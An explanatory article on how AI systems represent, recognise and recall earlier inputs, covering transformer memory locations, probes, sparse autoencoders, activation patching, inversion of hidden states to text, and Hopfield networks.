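# How AI systems represent, recognise and recall past inputs

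## What does it mean for an AI system to recognise or recall something?

An AI system's memory is whatever earlier inputs have left behind that can change how it handles later ones. Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that take in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and write by predicting one token after another. Such a model can complete a famous speech from its opening words or answer a question about a contract pasted in ten minutes earlier. With suitable software around it, it can also retrieve a message from months earlier. These abilities use different mechanisms, though they look alike from outside. "Trace" is a neutral word for what a past input leaves behind, wherever it is stored.

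A system recognises an input when it responds to it as one it has encountered before, whether or not it reproduces anything about it. It recalls an earlier input when it produces content from that input that the present cue does not contain. For example, a system might have encountered the invented sentence "The Orrin ferry stops running on the ninth of October." If it later responds to the words "Orrin ferry" as familiar, it recognises them. If somebody asks when the ferry stops and the system answers "the ninth of October", it recalls the date, which was not in the question.

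A person can be poor at recall and still perform normally on some kinds of recognition. Jon, a much-studied patient born at 26 weeks, has about half the normal volume of hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain on which memory for events depends. He has an IQ of 114 and went through normal schooling, yet according to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* he has trouble remembering television programmes he has just seen. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he did very badly on tests of recall but scored within normal limits on some tests of recognition. His condition is developmental amnesia, and the review *Episodic memory development* finds that people with it often do as well as healthy controls on multiple-choice tests. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* (Elward,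 Limond and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used both sorts of test with an eight-year-old patient. The child watched short animated videos, and had to supply an answer from a cue after some of them and pick it out from several options after others.

The opposite case, recall without recognition, is harder to find in people. The nearest example is probably patients with early hippocampal damage, who learn facts from events they cannot remember. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) call this a conundrum in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*. The example fits only loosely, because a patient may well find the fact itself familiar. A memory trace can also affect behaviour without supporting either recall or recognition. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* notes that people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, the region surrounding the hippocampus,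 still learn skills.

Recognition and recall can be separated in both directions in a language model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in a model's activations, the vectors of numbers the network computes as it processes an input. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of these directions respond to entities about which the model can recall facts, such as a known athlete, and others respond to unknown entities. An earlier version of the paper reports that pushing activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about people it could recall facts about, or invent attributes for unknown people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. In the second case, the model had the recognition signal but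 no facts to recall. This took an intervention, though, and without one the signal presumably accompanies real knowledge most of the time.

Recall without recognition looks more common in machines. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) collects evidence that image generators can produce near-exact copies of pictures from their training data, and that language models can reproduce passages of training text word for word. Nothing in a copied picture marks it as a copy, so someone has to search the training data to find out. In general, whether a given output is recalled or new remains an open question.

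Models also do badly at a related task, identifying text that they wrote themselves. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the models tested scored below the study's 90% baseline when asked whether a text was their own, and they did about as well as chance when asked to name the author from a list of ten models. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several studies that found some self-recognition, including one in which a chat-tuned version of Llama 3 succeeded and the version without that tuning did poorly. These results are only indirect evidence about recall without recognition, because a model's own output is not its training text.

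### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a way that suits questions about memory. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's numbers, uses them to compute a result, and adds that result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token that could come next.

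Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading information in and writing out its negative, perhaps to free up room.

A layer consists of a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and attention, which is the only part that moves information between positions. Attention consists of heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head scores the earlier positions by how well they match the current one, then copies a mixture of information from them, mostly from those with the highest scores. Where a head copies from is determined independently of what it copies.

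The weights are the numbers that define all these sums. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas activations are computed anew for every text. Weights can hold a trace of the training text even in a transformer with no layers. Such a model can only guess the next token from the current one, but its weights can still store the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

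### Four places to keep a trace

Surveys classify machine memory in incompatible ways. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit memory" for knowledge in the weights. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for what a model builds up while it reads, and does not cover the ordinary weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the store that a transformer builds up as it reads "parametric memory", while *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls it "working memory". Classifying memory by where the trace is stored is less confusing. There are four main places, and the ferry sentence could end up in any of them.

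Suppose the sentence was on a web page in the training data. During training, the model predicts each token of the sentence from the tokens before it, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The sentence is not stored in one place but leaves a tiny change spread across many weights, on top of the changes from all the other training text. If the model sees the sentence only once, the trace may be too faint for anyone to recover the sentence. A sentence repeated on many pages has a better chance of being recovered, since models tend to memorise frequent facts, as Jia and colleagues report from earlier work. After training, the trace lasts until someone retrains or edits the model. Every computation uses the weights, so the model does not look the sentence up in a separate step.

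**The key-value cache.** Now suppose the sentence appeared a page earlier in the text the model is processing. At each of its tokens, every attention layer computed keys, which later positions can match against, and values, which later positions can copy. The model stores these vectors for all earlier tokens in the key-value cache. When the text reaches the question "When does the Orrin ferry stop?", attention heads at the new positions compare their query vectors with the stored keys and copy information from the values at "ninth" and "October". The values at "October" can carry more than the word itself, because the model computed them from the residual stream, which by the middle layers can already contain information that attention brought over from "ferry" and "Orrin".

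The cache keeps fine detail, but it grows with every token. It usually disappears when the session ends, and some systems delete old entries sooner to save space. Zhoubian and colleagues add that models often fail to use all the text they can nominally take in, so a sentence can be in the cache and have no effect on the output.

**A fixed-size running state.** Recurrent models, such as Mamba and RWKV, store earlier text in a fixed-size array of numbers instead of a growing list. Each new token changes the array, weakening some of the old content and adding some information about the new token. The model therefore stores the ferry sentence in the same numbers as everything before it, and later tokens keep changing them. After fifty pages, the state might still reflect that the text was about ferries but only that the date was in autumn, not that it was the ninth of October. The model uses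 the state in its next step of computation, and a purely recurrent model has no other record of the earlier text.

Zhoubian and colleagues class the running state as long-term memory and the cache as short-term, although both usually vanish when the computation ends. They call the state long-term because it can summarise a very long stretch of text while staying the same size. This summary loses detail, and several designs try to avoid that loss. Jamba alternates attention layers with Mamba layers. Log-Linear Attention lets the number of states grow slowly with the length of the text and keeps recent passages in finer resolution than distant ones.

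**An outside store.** Finally, suppose a user sent the sentence to an assistant as a message in September. A program around the model can pass the message through an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector (its embedding), close to the vectors of similar texts. The program saves the vector together with the words. In October the user asks how to get to Orrin. The program embeds the question, looks for the nearest stored vectors and adds the matching texts to the language model's input. Once the model reads the sentence, it is in the key-value cache like any other text. The program used the vector to find the message, and the model got the date from the saved words.

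A record of this sort can persist across sessions until somebody changes or deletes it. Han and colleagues rate external stores as the easiest kind of memory to inspect and delete from, and traces inside the model as the hardest. They also hold that a search tool does not count as a memory unless there is also a way to decide what to save, what to do when two records conflict, and when to forget. *AI Meets Brain* lists practical drawbacks, including slow searches and irrelevant passages that hinder the model.

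Jia and colleagues compare the weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly and holds general knowledge, and the external store to the hippocampus, which quickly learns particular events. The comparison is a useful starting point, but the weights can also reproduce particular passages word for word, not just hold general knowledge. Han and colleagues caution that such parallels are not evidence that the two kinds of memory are equivalent.

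### When a trace is a representation

All of these traces are arrays of numbers, except the words saved in an outside store. Engineers call almost any such array a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use a stricter sense, which is more useful for asking which traces produce recall. In this sense, an activation represents something if it carries information about that thing and later processing uses that information. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out both conditions for language models. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, puts them more plainly in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, asking what the network knows and what it uses.

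"Information" has an exact meaning here. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as mutual information. For an activation R and a feature z of the input,

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

where H(R), the entropy of R, measures how unpredictable R is on average, and H(R | z) measures how unpredictable it remains once z is known. Say R takes one of two values equally often, which gives it an entropy of one bit. If its value always goes with whether the name in the text is a known one, then knowing z leaves nothing uncertain and R carries one bit about z. If the two are unrelated, R carries none.

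This condition is far too easy to meet. Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that by this standard alone a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. A person who finds their way with the map uses only the information about the streets. The same problem arises in language models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the information researchers can find in a model's neurons is not the same as the information the model uses.

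The network must also use the activation in a way that depends on its content. Merely affecting the output isn't enough, because nearly everything between a network's input and its output does that, and "representation" would then just mean "part of the mechanism". Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the strike at prey. Researchers have known of its role for decades and still argue about what exactly it represents. Yetman notes that somebody who mops up spilled milk with the map of Toronto is using the map but not its information about streets. In the ferry example, we could test for use of the content by altering the activation so that it encodes the first of May. If the model then answers "the first of May", it was using the date. If it produces gibberish, we have learned only that the activation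 affects the output in some way.

Harding adds that an activation should be able to misrepresent, meaning that later layers can treat an input as having a property it lacks. This seems to have happened in the model that invented facts about unknown people after researchers manipulated its recognition signal. An activation can misrepresent only if a later process uses it, because a correlation alone cannot be mistaken. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to networks whose workings match a simple algorithm. It concludes that their internal states can meet the conditions of information and use, although the match often appears only after a mathematical change of coordinates, such as a rotation.

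The same information can be represented in different formats, and the format affects what later processing can do with it. Baker and colleagues describe two relevant formats. In an iconic format, relations within the representation mirror relations in the thing represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In a language-like format, symbols combine by rules of syntax. Philosophers and psychologists have long disputed whether human mental images are more like the first or the second. An iconic trace of the ferry sentence would have parts standing for parts of the scene. A language-like trace would combine separate symbols for the ferry, the stopping and the date by rule, so another date could replace the ninth of October without changing the rest. A faint change across millions of weights does not clearly fit either format, and the model's input was tokens, not an image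 of a ferry.

The central question is whether what an AI system uses to recognise or recall something is like an image, a description, or neither. The answer may differ between the four places. An outside store, for example, can contain the original sentence alongside a vector that nobody could read as a sentence.

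## How can researchers tell what a system has kept of an input, and whether it uses it?

A transformer that has just read a text keeps nearly all of it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts almost never leave a standard language model in exactly the same state. This isn't obvious from the model's design, because several of its operations lose information on their own. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a layer uses it, makes vectors that differ only in length nearly identical, and attention blends many positions into one mixture.

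Their theorem concerns the activation at the last token, from which the model predicts what comes next. Let r(s; θ) be that vector when a model with weights θ reads the text s. Then, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of texts that fit within the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a function injective. The proof assumes that every component of the network is real-analytic, which roughly means very smooth, with no kinks or jumps. It also assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

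For any two different texts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. This one is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two texts different vectors, for instance weights that make one attention head copy from the first position where the texts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same vector. Training does not create such collisions either, because a training step can distort the space of possible weights but cannot map a region that has volume onto a set that has none.

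Someone can deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding is a more practical worry because it is not analytic and every real computer does it, so the experiments matter as well as the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues ran six models on 100,000 texts drawn from Wikipedia, web pages and code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They found no two vectors closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts whose vectors were closest together. This gave, by their count, over 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. These tests still cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025)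 also reports no exact collisions in Llama-3 or Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits.

### From activations back to text

Injectivity means that only one text fits a given activation, but it doesn't provide a way to find that text. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time. It needs the activations at every position of one layer, not just at the last position, and relies on each activation depending only on the current token and the ones before it.

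Suppose somebody has the activations for "The Orrin ferry stops running on the ninth of October" but not the words. SIPIT runs the model on candidate first tokens until one produces the observed first activation. That token must be "The". The algorithm keeps it in place and searches for the second token in the same way, then continues to the end of the text. Even if it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, the number of trials grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

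SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. About ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the algorithm did not rely on the text making sense. The theorem implies that the last activation alone would identify the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

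Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different kind of search on the same small model. They adjusted a free vector by gradient descent until the model's last-layer activation matched the target, and only then looked for real tokens near that vector. With their standard settings they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and a candidate list five times as long, they recovered 97.5%. They credit the longer list, but doubling the steps alone brought the rate to about 84%, so both changes probably helped. When they ran both methods on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and theirs recovered 96.

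Their failures cluster on the commonest tokens in English, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The vectors for these tokens lie close together, so a slight error in the search picks out a neighbour, whereas names and digits mostly came back intact. The errors reflect the search and not a gap in what the model kept, since SIPIT found the same words. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a network to do the inversion and recovered 94% of GPT-2 text openings exactly. (Recovering text from the single vector that an outside store keeps for a whole message is a harder problem, because there is no activation for each token.)

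It follows that the mere presence of information in an activation tells us very little. If the activation R determines the whole text, it also determines every property z of the text. Nothing about z remains uncertain once R is known, so H(z | R) = 0 and

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R) = H(z).

The activation then carries all the information about z, whatever z is. That includes whether the ferry sentence mentions a month, but also whether it has an even number of letters, which the model has presumably never needed to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that when a method fails to find some information about the text, the information is still there. They regard this as a sound basis for probing, but it also makes a successful probe less impressive, because the information was certain to be present.

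The same goes for having some effect on the output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem, under the same assumptions, to a model's next-token probabilities. Any difference between two texts therefore changes the output at least a little. The useful questions are whether a property is in a form that later layers can easily pick up, and whether changing it changes the output substantially and in the expected way.

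The theorem applies to the current text in a transformer's activations, but not to the fixed-size state of a recurrent model or to training text whose only trace is in the weights. In those two cases, much of the text may really be lost.

### Probes and the logit lens

A probe tests whether a property is easy to read. A researcher runs the model on many texts, saves the activation h from one layer for each, labels the texts for the property, and fits a simple classifier:

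p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a learned direction, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the classifier on texts it was not fitted to. If the classifier does well, the property is "linearly decodable", meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to predict it. Later layers also begin by computing weighted sums, so such a property is at least available to them.

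The classifier has to be simple. A powerful enough classifier could, in principle, rebuild the text from the activation and work out the property itself, so we would be measuring its abilities rather than the model's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that an expressive classifier can score well by exploiting noise.

Even a simple probe needs controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one, called a control task. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, such as always A for "ferry" and always B for "October", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones may also come from memorisation.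 A related control shuffles the labels among the examples to show what score the whole procedure produces by chance.

Another control is a classifier that gets only the text, rather than the model's activations. Word frequency, for example, correlates with part of speech, so a probe that seems to detect nouns may be detecting common words. If word counts predict the property as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence about the model's own processing. Probes for whether a passage was in the training data especially need this control, because passages in the data can easily differ in date or topic from those outside it.

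A probe that passes all these checks still does not show that the model uses the property. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe read one property with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. But intervening on the activations had by far its clearest effect around layer 5, which the probe's accuracy did not distinguish from the other layers.

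A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines models that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affected the final count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count there accurately, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer, apparently because the model had already finished moving information from those positions to others.

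The logit lens needs no labels or training. It applies the model's final step to the stream after an earlier layer. That step is softmax(W · norm(h_L)), where L is the last layer and W is a fixed matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing h_L with h_ℓ, the stream after layer ℓ, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. If a model is asked when the Orrin ferry stops, "October" might be far down the list after layer 10 and at the top after layer 25, which would suggest that the date reached this position between those layers.

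The method works best in late layers, where the stream is close to its final form. Earlier layers may hold the same information in different coordinates, and the lens then produces irrelevant tokens. A list without "October" is therefore weak evidence that the date is absent. The lens also shows only what bears on the next token. If the model is storing the fact that the sentence was about a ferry for use twenty tokens later, the list might not include anything about ferries. Like a probe, the lens only reads the activation, so the later layers might ignore or cancel what it shows.

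### Similarity analysis and a forgotten language

Probes test for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how two systems arrange the same inputs, without identifying what the arrangement is based on. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used this method to look for traces of a language that a speech-recognition model could no longer recognise. They were inspired by international adoptees, who may remember nothing of their birth language yet relearn its sounds unusually fast.

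Researchers trained a model on German speech for 8,400 updates and then switched it abruptly to French. To test how much German remained, they connected the part of the network that processes audio to the original German decoder, the part that writes the transcript. After about 4,000 updates of French, this combination predicted the next piece of a German transcript with 25.9% accuracy. However, the decoder also receives the preceding words of the transcript and can use them to predict what comes next. With shuffled input in place of the real audio, accuracy was still 25.4%. This baseline showed that the model had kept practically none of its old ability.

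For the similarity analysis, Plantinga and colleagues played 500 German recordings to the model. At each layer, they averaged the activations over time to get one vector per recording, then computed the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors, which gave a list of 124,750 similarities. They made the same list for a model trained only on German and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A high correlation means that recordings that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Rotating all of a model's vectors together does not change the angles between them, so the method can compare networks whose individual activations do not correspond.

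A correlation like this means little without reference points. The researchers set the upper one by comparing pairs of models trained on the same language from different random starts, and the lower one by comparing a German-only model with a French-only model. In the first four of the twelve audio layers, the correlation for the model that had switched from German to French settled about 8% above the lower reference point on their normalised scale, and further training on French did not reduce it. The later layers showed almost no trace of the earlier German training.

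This is suggestive, but a control model that had started with English instead of German scored about 6%, and the margins of error overlap. English and German are related, so the similarity might come from features they share. Similarity analysis could not distinguish a trace of German from a trace of Germanic languages in general, or show whether the trace had any effect.

The researchers answered both questions better with a relearning test. When they trained the models on German, the one with early German training reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model, and in 12.8% fewer than the model that had started with English. So it had kept something from German in particular, and this helped it relearn the language. Ebbinghaus found the same effect, called savings, in human memory in the nineteenth century.

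To find where the advantage came from, the researchers exchanged groups of layers between this model and the French-only one before retraining. The gap between the two was smallest when they exchanged the first four layers, though the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the advantage "disappeared". Consistent with that location, probes could read German speech sounds more easily in the early and middle layers of the model that had once learned German, but not in the last ones. The trace therefore consists mostly of low-level features of sound. It does not support recognition or recall of German words, and it shows up in behaviour only when training resumes.

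### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind Ferrando and colleagues' recognition signals, lets a researcher inspect the parts of an activation one by one. In symbols, it approximates the activation x as

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The dictionary directions d₁ to dₙ are the same for every input, and b is a constant vector. The strengths f₁ to fₙ depend on x, are never negative, and are nearly all zero for any one token. In the basic version, training minimises

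‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

so that the sum comes close to the original while using few directions, with λ setting the balance between the two aims. A dictionary may have anything from 16,000 to a million directions for an activation of a few thousand numbers. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is active and give it a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

With this method, researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. But the label, written by a person or another model, may be wrong about what the examples have in common, and the method leaves out the difference between x and x̂, which the network may be using. It is also hard to check whether the dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses, since nobody has a list of the correct directions.

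Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for indirect evidence that an autoencoder's directions match concepts in the model. They reasoned that if the directions do match, a probe built on them should do better than one built on raw activations, especially when data are scarce or messy. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they fitted a probe to the directions whose activations differed most between the two classes. Then they compared a researcher who could choose only among ordinary methods with one who could also choose the autoencoder probe. Both had to choose using validation data before seeing the test results.

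The extra option made the results slightly worse under normal conditions. It didn't help on average when there were few examples or very unequal classes, and when the researchers corrupted some of the labels, plain logistic regression did at least as well. The autoencoder probes often generalised worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. For example, one task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with test sentences in altered language. The eight directions the procedure chose included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for scientific equipment. Dropping the less relevant directions helped a little.

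Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out other uses for autoencoders, and finding unexpected directions differs from classifying with known labels. Still, a neat label for a direction is best treated as a hypothesis. The evidence for the recognition signals is stronger, because intervening on them changed the model's behaviour.

### Removing and replacing parts of the computation

All the methods so far read activations without altering them. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene. Ablation is the crude way: set the output of a component to zero, run the model again and see how much worse it does. The same idea works for a single direction v of length one. Subtracting the activation's component along v,

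h′ = h − (h · v)v

leaves everything else in place. Researchers have used this to test directions that a probe found, by measuring how far the model's performance falls once the direction is gone.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, combined this approach with a sparse autoencoder and found that most of what a probe read made little difference to the model's answers. The probe predicted whether a statement was true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers ranked the autoencoder's features by their importance to the probe and, separately, by their importance to the model's own answer. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

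Researchers who remove part of a network to see whether it matters need to compare the result with random removals, because removing almost any part does some damage. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave 17 language models sequences of words with an abstract pattern to complete. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 attention heads that attend mainly to the odd word out in a sequence lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 heads at random typically brought accuracy below 50%, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the chosen heads matter more than others.

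A small effect is also hard to interpret, since other heads may compensate for the missing ones. Looking for the directions in which small changes affect the prediction most doesn't help much either. When Bell removed the 128 most sensitive directions from a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the predictions hardly changed, but keeping only those directions ruined the predictions. The results for GPT-2 were roughly the reverse. Bell estimated the directions for the larger models from only 200 examples and found them unstable, so the result is preliminary.

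**Activation patching** replaces an activation with one from another run, rather than with zero, so it can test what the activation contributes. In Pinier and colleagues' task, for example, the sequence "hat hat hat pen hat hat hat" follows the pattern AAABAAAB, so the next word should be "pen". Scrambling the first four words gives "pen hat pen pen hat hat hat", which has the same vocabulary and the same last three words but no longer follows the pattern. The solved examples that come before the sequence are scrambled in the same way.

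The procedure takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the intact prompt and saves the output of one attention head at the last position. Next, the researcher runs it on the scrambled prompt and notes the probability of "pen", say 0.30. Finally, the researcher runs the scrambled prompt again, but substitutes the saved output for what that head would have produced, and lets the rest of the computation continue as usual. If the probability of "pen" rises to 0.45, the head's contribution is

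0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

If it stays at 0.30, this head's output makes no difference here, even if a probe could read the pattern from it perfectly.

The 0.15 could mean that the saved output carries the pattern, or only that it carries the word "pen", depending on the choice of prompts. To address this, Pinier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many intact prompts with different words, then patched the average into a scrambled prompt. The average keeps what the intact prompts have in common and mostly loses the particular words. Patching can also miss a head if another head does the same thing, and it measures a head's effect only in the situation set up by the prompts. Still, it worked very well for finding the heads that matter on this task. Removing the top-ranked eighth of the heads lowered the 17 models' accuracy by about 43 percentage points more, on average, than removing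 the same number at random.

### A pattern the model encodes but fails to use

Pinier and colleagues also found what they call repetition heads, which attend mainly to the repeated words in a sequence. In Llama-3.1-70B, these tend to occupy the same layers as heads whose output reflects the abstract pattern, whatever words or format it comes in. The repetition heads plausibly detect the pattern and pass it on. When the researchers removed the 130 most typical repetition heads, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, which fits this explanation.

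They then checked whether the later heads had lost the pattern. Before the removal, they had trained a classifier to tell from the outputs of 73 later heads which of the eight patterns a prompt followed. It was right every time, compared with 12.6% when the labels were shuffled, which is about chance. After the removal, the same classifier was still right every time. A perfect score could hide a partial loss, but they also had a graded measure, the similarity between the heads' arrangement of the prompts in multiple-choice form and in open-ended form, and it rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. Removing 130 of the heads that attend to the odd word out lowered the model's accuracy more, by 15 points, and the classifier still made no mistakes.

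Pinier and colleagues conclude only that the repetition heads are not essential to the pattern information they measured. But their results also show that this information was still present when the model failed. The classifier identified the pattern on all trials, including the 35% that the model then got wrong. Even the intact model got 29.5% of trials wrong, although the pattern was fully readable inside it.

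Even so, the pattern probably contributed to many of the model's correct answers. Encoding the pattern is also not enough to complete it. A model could register that a sequence has the form AAABAAAB and still have to find which word stands for B and copy it. The repetition heads may contribute to that later step. A more direct test would be to replace the pattern information in the later heads with that of a different pattern and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

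## How can a network retrieve a whole memory from part of it?

A program retrieves an item from ordinary computer memory by supplying the address where it is stored. A content-addressable memory instead recalls the whole item from part of its content. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. An ideal memory would return the full reference, with journal and page, from "& Wannier, (1941)", or even from the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)".

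Hopfield described a network of very simple units that retrieves a whole memory from part of it without searching through a list. Attention in transformers and the fixed-size states of many recurrent models use nearly the same arithmetic. These two differ mainly in how they deal with interference between stored patterns, a problem Hopfield's network already had.

### Hopfield's network

Each unit has a state of +1 or −1 and a connection to every other unit. (Hopfield's own units had the states 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the arithmetic easier.) A pattern is a list of states, one per unit. If ξ_i is the state of unit i in pattern ξ, the weight between units i and j is

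W_ij = the sum of ξ_i ξ_j over all stored patterns, with W_ii = 0.

Each pattern therefore adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same state in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if their states differ.

To recall a pattern, we set the units to the cue and let them update one at a time, in random order. The updating unit computes its input

h_i = W_i1 s_1 + W_i2 s_2 + … + W_iN s_N

from the current states s of all N units, then switches to +1 if the input is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Recall is over when no unit changes any more.

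Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns:

a = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)
b = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)

The first unit has the same state as the second in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2. It differs from the seventh and eighth units in both patterns, which makes those weights −2. With each of the other four units it agrees in one pattern and differs in the other, so those weights are 0. Now flip the first unit of a and use the result as a cue:

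s = (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

The input to the first unit is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6. This is positive, so the unit switches to +1, and the network is back at a. The other seven units already have the same sign as their inputs, so they stay as they are whichever unit updates first.

Hopfield proved that the process always comes to rest by defining an energy,

E = −½ × the sum of W_ij s_i s_j over all i and j.

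When unit i changes its state by Δs_i, the energy changes by −Δs_i h_i. Each update can only move a unit towards the sign of its input, so the energy can't rise, and because the number of states is finite, the network must stop. In the example, the energy falls from −12 for the cue to −24 for a. People often picture this as a ball rolling downhill into the nearest valley, with one valley for each memory. The proof requires symmetric weights (W_ij = W_ji), but Hopfield found that small networks with random, asymmetric weights also settled most of the time, usually in a stable state and sometimes in a short cycle or a small region of states.

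The network stores both patterns in the same 28 connections, so neither has a place of its own. The units could stand for anything. Hopfield assumed that earlier processing would already have turned an input, such as a picture, into suitable features. A network could complete patterns made of image parts or of symbols in a description, so we can't infer the format of a memory from completion alone.

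### Interference and false memories

The patterns a and b don't disturb each other because they agree in exactly half of their positions. Random patterns do so only approximately. If a network holds K random patterns and its current state is the first of them, the input to unit i is

h_i = (N − 1) ξ¹_i + the sum over the other patterns of ξ_i × (their overlap with the first pattern).

The first term is the signal, which keeps the unit in its correct state. The second is noise, which averages zero but has a typical size of about √(KN). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about √(N/K), so it depends on the number of patterns per unit, K/N.

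Hopfield simulated networks of 100 units. With five stored patterns, nearly all of the patterns were stable. With fifteen, about half led to stable states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to quite different states. He concluded that a network can hold about 0.15 patterns per unit before errors become severe. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated a limit of 0.138 patterns per unit for very large networks with ±1 units. At that load, about 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong. Perfect recall has a stricter limit of N/(2 ln N) patterns, where N is the number of units. For 1,000 units, this is about 72 patterns, compared with 138 when some errors are allowed.

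From the signal-to-noise ratio alone, we would expect only about 0.4% of units to be wrong at the limit. The actual figure is higher because each wrong unit affects the inputs of all the others and can cause further errors. Above the limit, these errors multiply until hardly anything of the pattern is left, which is why recall collapses so abruptly.

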